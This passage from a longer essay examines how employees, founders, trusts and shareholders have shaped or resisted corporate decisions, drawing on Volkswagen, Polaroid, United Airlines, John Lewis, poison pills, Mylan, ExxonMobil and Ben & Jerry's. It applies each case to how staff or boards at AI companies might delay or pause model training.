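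The reprieve was temporary. In 2026 Volkswagen's supervisory board approved a plan to cut another 50,000 jobs and look for other uses for four German plants. Car production at those plants will wind down from 2031, just after the job guarantee expires. Finance.ua's *Volkswagen погодив план найбільшої реструктуризації в історії* reports that managers had considered calling a special shareholder meeting to push their plans through against the workers and Lower Saxony. The agreement made that unnecessary, and it will limit the supervisory board's influence over the group.

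Volkswagen's staff delayed the closures for several years and won concessions for the people affected, but they could not hold out indefinitely while Chinese carmakers took the company's customers. AI staff who won a delay would face the same pressure from rivals, who release new models much more often than carmakers do.

Staff directors did little for the public. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The company sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide while workers held half the seats on its supervisory board. Workers' representatives can also become too close to managers. In the early 2000s Volkswagen executives secretly paid the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, almost €2 million in bonuses, and German courts later convicted him and the company's personnel director.

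### Bringing staff directors to America

An American AI company could give its employees board seats without a new law. Delaware lets a company create a class of shares that elects particular directors, so Anthropic could add this right to its Class E shares if the founders agreed. Even one seat might change the result of a vote. While one of the trust's board seats was vacant in 2026, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If a staff director had replaced one of the shareholder directors, that director could have joined the trust's three to pass a pause by four votes to two.

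A company could also copy Volkswagen's two-thirds rule and apply it to training runs above a certain size. On a board of seven, approval would then take five votes, so three staff directors could stop a run. But these directors would have to keep much of what they learned secret, even from the employees who elected them, so they might not be able to tell those employees whether the company had skipped a test.

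Executives who dislike the idea of worker-elected directors will not adopt it voluntarily. Two US Senate bills would have required large companies to let workers elect some of their directors. According to Jäger and colleagues, the share was a third under the *Reward Work Act* and 40% under the *Accountable Capitalism Act*. Neither became law. A German-style law might also miss some AI developers, because Germany exempts organisations with mainly charitable or scientific aims. OpenAI would have had a good claim to that exemption in its early years as a nonprofit laboratory.

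Works councils face a bigger legal obstacle. American labour law forbids employers to set up or support a staff body that deals with them over working conditions, a rule meant to prevent sham unions. When Volkswagen wanted a works council at its factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee, most lawyers thought the workers would need an independent union first. In February 2014 the workers voted against a union by 712 to 626. Staff at an AI company who wanted a works council would have to win a union vote or persuade Congress to change the law.

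### How Polaroid's staff plan stopped a takeover

Employees can also gain votes by owning shares together. In an employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds shares for the staff and credits them to individual accounts over several years. The instant-camera maker Polaroid set up a plan in July 1988 and put 9.7 million shares into it, about 14% of the company. Employees helped fund the shares by accepting lower pay.

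Shamrock Holdings, an investment group owned by Roy Disney's family, was trying to buy Polaroid, first for $42 a share and later for $45. Delaware had just passed a law to make hostile takeovers harder. A bidder who bought 15% of a company against the board's wishes generally had to wait three years before merging with it, unless the same offer brought the bidder's holding to at least 85%. Few bidders could afford to wait, because they usually borrowed most of the money for a takeover and needed the merger to repay it from the company's cash.

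The 14% mattered because of how Delaware law calculates the 85% threshold, which counts shares in a staff plan only if employees can decide confidentially whether to sell them. The table shows what a bidder would have needed if none of the plan's shares were for sale.

| Who decides whether to sell the plan's shares | Shares the bidder needs | As a proportion of the shares outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
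| A trustee | 73% of the company | 85% |
| Employees, confidentially | 85% of the company | 99% |

Some shareholders always forget to reply or refuse on principle, so reaching 99% is practically impossible. Polaroid let its employees decide.

A trustee and an employee would also judge an offer differently. Federal pension law obliges a trustee to protect the staff's financial interests as savers, so the trustee will find it hard to refuse a bid of $45 for shares that trade at $35. An employee can refuse because she expects the bidder to close her laboratory, unlike the free riders who hold out only for a better price. She could also refuse because she thinks the bidder would be reckless with a dangerous technology, a reason a trustee could hardly act on.

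Employees have less say in a new share plan, because at first most of its shares belong to no particular employee. Polaroid's plan told its trustee to handle those shares by following the choices of employees who already had shares. But in 1995 a federal court held that Polaroid's trustee had to use its own judgement for the unassigned shares.

Polaroid's chief executive, MacAllister Booth, denied that he had designed the plan as a takeover defence and said it was meant to pay staff and improve morale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The chief executive of Polaroid Corp. denied* (1988). Shamrock replied that Polaroid's own documents showed it hurrying to finish the plan before a "raider surfaces", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid's Rush on ESOP Illegal, Shamrock Claims*. In January 1989 the Delaware judge Carolyn Berger accepted that the plan was partly defensive but upheld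 it as fundamentally fair to shareholders.

The staff plan was one of three defences. Polaroid also bought back some of its own shares and sold $300 million of preferred stock to a friendly investment fund, which gave the fund about 8% of the votes. After the buyback, the fund and the staff plan would together control about a third of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Shamrock gave up in March, on the day Delaware's highest court let the buyback go ahead.

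Polaroid's staff never had to refuse the offer, because the expectation that they would was enough to stop it. They kept their jobs for the time being, and so did the executives who had created the plan. But the plan gave the staff no say in what Polaroid did next. The company went bankrupt in 2001, after digital cameras ruined its business, and the staff's shares became almost worthless.

### When United Airlines' staff owned most of the company

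In July 1994, pilots, mechanics and salaried staff at United Airlines gave up nearly $5 billion in future pay and benefits in exchange for 55% of the company's stock and three of its twelve board seats. Flight attendants decided not to take part. United's unions had bargained for their shares and were ready to oppose the executives, whereas Polaroid's executives had created the staff plan there and could count on its support.

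United's workers used their influence several times. In 1995 the company dropped the idea of buying the airline USAir after United's pilots and mechanics objected, partly because they feared that a merger would cost them seniority. In 1998 the pilots' union helped to stop United's president, John Edwardson, from becoming chief executive. So the staff of a large American company did block a big expansion, but partly to protect their own careers.

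Staff ownership did not end the conflict over pay at United. In the summer of 2000, many pilots refused overtime during contract talks, which forced the airline to cancel thousands of flights, and they won raises of more than 20%. In the autumn of 2002, the trustee of the staff plan began selling the employees' shares to save what it could, and United went bankrupt that December. A trustee with a duty to protect savings had again put money first, this time by selling the stock that gave the staff their votes.

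### Would staff votes make a company cautious?

*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), by Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck, compared listed American companies in which employees held a large block of votes with other companies. Those with a large employee block invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks and grew more slowly. Slow-growing companies may be more likely to set up employee share plans, so the votes might not have caused the difference.

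The researchers explain this by saying that employees care about their wages as well as their shares, and that growth puts wages at risk. This may not hold in an AI company. Suppose an expansion at either an airline or an AI company would raise the share price by 20% but give each employee a 10% chance of losing their job, which would cost them $200,000. Each employee's expected loss is $20,000. An airline mechanic with $20,000 of stock would gain only $4,000, so he would vote no. An AI engineer with $2 million of stock would gain $400,000, so she would vote yes.

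AI staff already own more valuable stakes than Polaroid's or United's workers did, but they hold them individually and often cannot vote them. To gain influence over strategy, they would need voting rights on unvested shares, a way to cast their votes together and a confidential ballot. Even then, their votes would matter more in a merger than in a decision about training, because shareholders do not normally vote on training. Staff who wanted to affect the pace of development would need board seats as well as shares, as United's workers had.

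### John Lewis and its elected council

The John Lewis Partnership, which runs British department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets, has no outside shareholders. Its founder, John Spedan Lewis, began handing the company to trustees in 1929 and gave up his remaining shares and ultimate control in 1950 (John Lewis Partnership, 2025). The trust now owns the company for the benefit of its roughly 65,700 employees, who cannot sell their stake but share in the profits through an annual bonus.

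Staff at the John Lewis Partnership elect a Partnership Council of about 60 people, which questions the chair twice a year. According to *How We Share Power*, published by the Partnership, the council picks some of the company's directors and three of the trust's five directors, and it can dismiss the chair. But the chair chooses their own successor, sits on the trust with a deputy they choose, and can veto any change the council wants to make to the constitution.

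A council helps with the collective action problem. An ordinary employee who wants to challenge the chair has to find allies, read the accounts and risk annoying her manager. Colleagues expect council members to challenge the chair, and regular meetings give them the chance to do so. The council is also small enough that everyone notices who stays silent, and members do not have to wonder whether enough others will turn up.

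In May 2023, the council held two votes on the chair, Sharon White. The company had lost £234 million before tax and paid no bonus, and 85% of the staff who answered a survey lacked confidence that it could carry out its strategy, according to Personnel Today. The Retail Bulletin's *John Lewis chair Sharon White wins confidence vote* reports that the council voted that it was dissatisfied with the past year under White but supported her to continue. Neither vote was binding. White left in 2024 as the shortest-serving chair in the company's history. The vote of dissatisfaction may have weakened her, though the losses alone could explain her departure.

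White had also considered selling a minority stake to outside investors to raise £1 billion to £2 billion. The sale would have meant changing the constitution, and the trustees could have blocked it, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023). The sale never happened, and in March 2026 the John Lewis Partnership (2026) said it could keep funding its own investments. Here the trust did protect the company from new investors who might have pressed for faster returns.

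Staff control has been less useful against ordinary management decisions. John Lewis's workforce fell by about 3,300 in the year to January 2026. City AM's *John Lewis boss takes 20 per cent pay rise* called this job cuts, while FashionUnited's *John Lewis increases chairman's salary amidst workforce reduction* attributed most of the fall to roles left unfilled. In October the company recognised a union, Usdaw, for the first time. The blog post *John Lewis* (kmflett, 2026) points out that the agreement does not yet cover pay, and argues that ownership gave shop-floor staff little chance to oppose closures. The council's disputes with the company's chairs have been about profits, bonuses and jobs, and a retailer's staff rarely have to weigh their pay against a danger to the public.

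An AI company could not copy the whole John Lewis arrangement. John Lewis found it hard to raise £2 billion without outside shareholders, and Anthropic needs many times that for its computing. But a trust can hold votes without owning the company, as Anthropic's already does. Its trustees now pick their own successors. An elected staff council could choose some of them instead. Choosing three of the five would match the John Lewis trust.

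Staff at an AI company would have more money at stake in such elections than staff at John Lewis. In 2026 John Lewis paid a bonus of 2%, or £500 to someone who earns £25,000, so its staff can vote against the most profitable plan without losing much. An engineer with $2 million of stock could lose far more. An AI company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying more in cash and less in shares, but it would then struggle to recruit against rivals that offered stock.

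A council might have been most useful at OpenAI in 2023. After the directors dismissed Altman, they could have shown their evidence to 30 elected employees who had promised to keep it confidential. The council might still have demanded his return, because staff were waiting for a share sale, but at least some staff representatives would have read the case against him first.

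## How have shareholders and founders in other firms resisted takeovers or changed course?

Polaroid's employee share plan helped to stop a takeover because the bidder could not count on buying those shares. Most companies lack a loyal group of shareholders like this, and a shareholder who would vote against a bid may still sell to the bidder. Companies and lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to make shareholders decide together, or to let the board decide for them.

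### What a poison pill does to a bidder

A poison pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at half price if the bidder acquires more than a set stake, often between 10% and 20%, without the board's approval. The New York lawyer Martin Lipton devised the pill in 1982, and Delaware's highest court upheld it in 1985.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and a bidder triggers the pill by buying 20 million of them for $2 billion. The holders of the other 80 million shares may now buy two new shares at $50 each for every share they own. If they all do, they pay the company $8 billion for 160 million new shares.

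| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 100 million | 260 million |
| Value of the company | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Value of one share | $100 | $69.23 |
| Bidder's stake | 20% | 7.7% |
| Value of the bidder's shares | $2 billion | $1.38 billion |

The bidder loses about $615 million to the other shareholders. They don't need to trust each other for this to work, because each profits by paying $50 for a share worth $69. Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill on purpose. When the software company Versata triggered one at its rival Selectica in 2008, its stake fell from 6.7% to 3.3%.

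The board can cancel a poison pill for a bidder it likes. Any other bidder has to persuade shareholders to elect new directors, who can then cancel it. The pill replaces thousands of separate decisions to sell with a single vote. Until that vote, the directors can refuse an offer that most shareholders want.

A poison pill can also hinder shareholders who don't want to buy the company. In 2020 the pipeline operator Williams adopted one that took effect at 5% ownership and counted investors as a single holder if they knowingly acted in parallel. Six pension funds with 1% each might have triggered it by campaigning together. A Delaware judge struck it down in 2021, partly because it discouraged shareholders from talking to one another.

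### Why a bidder may have to win two elections

A staggered board, which usually puts only a third of its seats up for election each year, makes a poison pill much stronger. A bidder who wins every contested seat still has to wait for a second annual meeting to gain a majority.

The industrial gas company Airgas had both defences when a competitor, Air Products, bid for it in 2010. Air Products won all three board seats up for election that September, but its own candidates then agreed with the other directors that $70 a share was too little. In February 2011 a Delaware judge let Airgas keep the pill, although he thought shareholders had all the information they needed to decide for themselves. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell itself to another company for $143 a share.

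Airgas's shareholders gained from the delay, but most shareholders in that position have not. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), a study of hostile bids from the late 1990s by Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian, found that an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. Shareholders of the companies that stayed independent generally ended up worse off than if they had accepted the bid. Pills alone look less harmful. Robert Comment and William Schwert found in *Poison or Placebo?* (1995) that pills did little to deter takeovers and were associated with higher prices for the shareholders who sold.

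Whether managers protected from takeovers slow their companies down matters more here than the price. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared American factories before and after states passed laws against hostile takeovers. They report that protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, while wages rose and productivity fell. These managers seem to have wanted an easier life, which differs from being cautious about a dangerous product. An AI founder whose wealth is mostly in company shares may not want an easier life.

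However, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed companies that adopted or dropped staggered boards and found that these boards did not reduce company value on average. Companies that did a lot of research even gained value, perhaps because their managers could commit to projects that take years to pay off. An AI company could use that freedom to test for safety longer or to build a bigger data centre.

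Investors have largely got rid of staggered boards at big American companies. Between 2011 and 2014, a Harvard clinic that Bebchuk directed helped pension funds and other investors file proposals to end them, and about 100 large companies agreed to hold annual elections for every director. These votes were advisory too, but they often won large majorities because the big fund managers already supported annual elections.

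In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, do not have to seek the best price when they sell control, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board now has a stronger legal basis for choosing a more careful buyer over one that offers more money.

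### The same offer for everyone

Equal-terms rules stop a bidder from dividing shareholders by paying some of them more. Since 1986, American rules have required anyone making a public offer for a class of shares to open it to every holder and pay them all the highest price any of them receives. But these rules do not cover shares the bidder buys privately, or a later merger in which the remaining holders get less.

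Britain goes further by requiring anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy all the other shares at the highest price they paid in the past year. A bidder who buys the founders' 30% at $150 a share must offer everyone else at least $150, even if the shares are worth only $100.

British bids also fail unless the bidder ends up with more than half of the votes, and a successful bid must stay open for another two weeks. This removes most of the pressure in Hart and Zingales's example, in which a holder who disliked the bid sold for $120 because waiting would get her only $110. Under the British rules, she could follow her conscience and refuse at first, then still sell for $120 if the bid succeeded without her.

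Neither a poison pill nor an equal-terms rule would have helped Windsurf's staff, because Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired some of its people without buying any shares.

### The foundation that blocked Teva

In April 2015 the Israeli drug company Teva offered about $40 billion, or $82 a share, for Mylan, a maker of generic medicines. Mylan was run from Pennsylvania but had moved its legal home to the Netherlands two months earlier. Dutch companies can give an independent foundation an option to buy enough preferred shares to match all the ordinary shares. Mylan had set up such a foundation less than three weeks before Teva's offer.

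The foundation used its option on 23 July and received about 488 million preferred shares, which gave it half of the votes. The shares had a face value of one euro cent each, and the foundation had to pay only a quarter of that, or about €1.2 million in total. Teva could not have outvoted the foundation even if every ordinary shareholder had sold to it. Four days later Teva gave up and agreed to buy Allergan's generics business.

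The foundation's directors had a duty to protect Mylan and its stakeholders, including employees and patients, and owned no Mylan shares themselves. The foundation gave up its preferred shares that September, once the takeover threat had passed. Under Dutch rules, such a defence is meant to be temporary, and a foundation that holds more than 30% of the votes for over two years may have to bid for the whole company.

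Mylan's shareholders would have done much better if Teva had bought the company. Mylan's shares never reached the $82 that Teva offered, and traded at about $16 when Mylan merged with part of Pfizer in 2020. Half of Teva's offer was in its own shares, which also collapsed, but the cash half alone was about $41 per Mylan share. Resisting the takeover did not make Mylan act with more restraint either. In 2016 American politicians attacked it for raising the price of a pair of EpiPens, which treat severe allergic reactions, to about $600.

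An AI company could use a similar foundation to stop a buyer who wanted to close its safety team. The foundation would normally have no power over the company's own managers, so it could not stop them from hurrying.

Ordinary shareholders can sometimes stop a deal without a defence like this. In 2015, Mylan made a hostile bid of its own for the drug company Perrigo. It needed more than half of Perrigo's shares, but shareholders offered only about 40%, and the bid failed. Those who refused mostly thought the price was too low, so each had a financial reason of their own to hold on to their shares.

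### How 0.02% of Exxon won three board seats

Engine No. 1, a new San Francisco investment fund, owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil when it nominated four directors in December 2020. At the shareholder meeting in May 2021, three of them won seats on the twelve-member board.

Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on the campaign. Exxon was worth roughly $250 billion at the time of the vote, so a 1% rise in its value would have brought all the shareholders $2.5 billion but Engine No. 1 only $500,000. To recover its costs from its shares alone, the fund needed to add about 25% to Exxon's value. By Olson's reasoning, it should have left the job to someone else. But it also sought a private reward, the fame that beating Exxon would bring to an unknown fund. It launched a fund for the general public a month after the vote.

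Engine No. 1 needed other shareholders' votes, so it chose an argument that would appeal to them. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, and the fund told shareholders that the company had spent too much on poor projects and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. Three of the fund's four candidates had worked in the energy industry. Investors who cared only about returns could support the same candidates as those who cared about the climate.

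Three large public pension funds, two in California and one in New York, supported the campaign. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of the shares. BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. These managers rarely pay for a campaign themselves, but they can vote for someone else's candidates at almost no cost.

Proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders how to vote, also helped. The largest, ISS, backed three of the candidates, and Glass Lewis backed two. Fund managers that own shares in thousands of companies can't study every contest, so many follow these recommendations or at least start with them. Each investor also knows that many others have read the same advice, and so has less reason to fear being alone in supporting a challenger. Investors may soon lose some of this help, since Glass Lewis plans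 to stop giving all its clients the same standard recommendations from 2027.

### What Exxon did next

Exxon's new directors did not turn it away from oil. In January 2022 the company promised to reach net zero by 2050, but only for emissions from its own operations, leaving out the much larger amount from the fuel its customers burn. It planned to spend $15 billion on lower-carbon projects over six years, and had raised this to as much as $30 billion by the end of 2024. A year later it cut the figure by about a third.

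Meanwhile, Exxon bought the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Exxon's oil and gas output rose from the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025. Oil prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Exxon earned a record $56 billion in 2022, so the financial case for spending less on oil looked much weaker than it had during the pandemic.

Exxon also became tougher with small shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over their proposal that it cut emissions faster. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued its case against Arjuna until Arjuna promised not to file another one. In September 2025 the SEC's staff let Exxon invite individual shareholders to give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting.

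A campaign like Engine No. 1's could not win at Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic while their founders controlled the vote. It could win at Microsoft or Amazon, where an investor might argue that rushed models would lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But the directors would still answer to the same shareholders, and if a faster schedule became more profitable, the directors would probably do what Exxon's did.

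### When investors moved from asking to insisting

Large investors have also tried to press companies together. Climate Action 100+, a coalition that began in 2017, grew to about 700 investors who shared the work of questioning the world's biggest polluters. A pension fund could lead the talks with one oil company and rely on other members to handle the other companies, while a single campaigner would have to do it all.

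In June 2023 the coalition announced that it would ask companies to carry out their climate plans rather than just publish them. Republican politicians were already accusing it of breaking antitrust law, and a committee of the House of Representatives was demanding documents. In February 2024 JPMorgan's fund management arm and State Street left, and BlackRock limited its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements were inconsistent with its independence in voting and in talking to companies.

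Another group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its work in January 2025, days after BlackRock left. It later relaunched with weaker commitments that no longer required members to aim for net zero by 2050.

The climate coalitions lost their largest American members when they began asking companies to change what they did. A coalition that demanded slower AI training could lose members the same way. Political pressure was probably as important as the law, since several asset managers left before any court had ruled against them, and their clients included Republican states that could move their money elsewhere.

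### The promise Unilever made to Ben & Jerry's

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained only an ethics board whose members Google never named. The founders of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, won far more detailed protection when the consumer goods group Unilever bought their company in 2000.

Ben & Jerry's board approved Unilever's offer of $43.60 a share, which valued the deal at $326 million, according to Unilever (2000). The offer was nearly 25% above the market price. The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000) reported that neither founder, Ben Cohen or Jerry Greenfield, favoured the sale, but that shareholders were pressing them to accept.

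The company had some ways to refuse a takeover. The founders held shares with extra votes, and Vermont law let directors consider employees and the community as well as the share price. The company also had a poison pill. The merger agreement required the board to waive the pill for Unilever and barred it from doing so for anyone else without Unilever's consent.

Ben Cohen later gave a court the full agreement (Cohen, 2022, *Declaration of Ben Cohen*). Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors on Ben & Jerry's board, the chief executive and one other. The remaining nine picked their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of that director's group asked it to.

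The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing ingredient standards or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that this would damage the essential character of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's former chief counsel, said the board's permanence set the deal apart from similar ones: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The board's lawyers quote him in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

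For two decades the two sides kept their arguments private. The board says it objected when the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, and that Unilever kept the factory open. So the promise held for a long time on at least some decisions that cost the owner money.

### A dispute the board could not win

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its board had pushed for this over the objections of its parent company, Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank.

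Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. It is hard to dispute that the directors' actions backfired, but less certain that they hurt investors. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a short period that July, though the company had also just published disappointing results. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

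Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be wary of giving such directors power that nobody can take away. The same events also support the view that the directors had too little power. They could announce a decision about the brand, but Unilever controlled the company's staff and the sale of its assets. A board that can object but cannot carry out its decisions may provoke the owner without stopping it.

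Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever over the transfer and settled in December 2022. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and withholding promised payments. It later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. In 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the charity's trustees had resisted an audit.

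In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years on the board, including years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct that Magnum required. By January 2026 only two of the eight directors were left, both with links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

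On 21 August a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He ruled that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may decide that Magnum had no right to push them out.

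Founders of an AI start-up who wanted a safety board to survive a sale would need to close the gaps in this contract. They would need to give the board an explicit right to sue in the company's name and bar the buyer from changing who may serve on it. Unlike OpenAI's critics, they could not count on an attorney general, because no public official has a duty to protect the social mission of a company that has never been a charity.

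Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace the foundation. Cohen argued that the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties and creating a toxic culture, and her lawyers accused Magnum of trying to intimidate her (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

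By late October the founders of Ben & Jerry's were exploring a way to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares through an employee stock ownership plan. Magnum would have to agree, but it said the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Cohen said all he could do was try to build public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.
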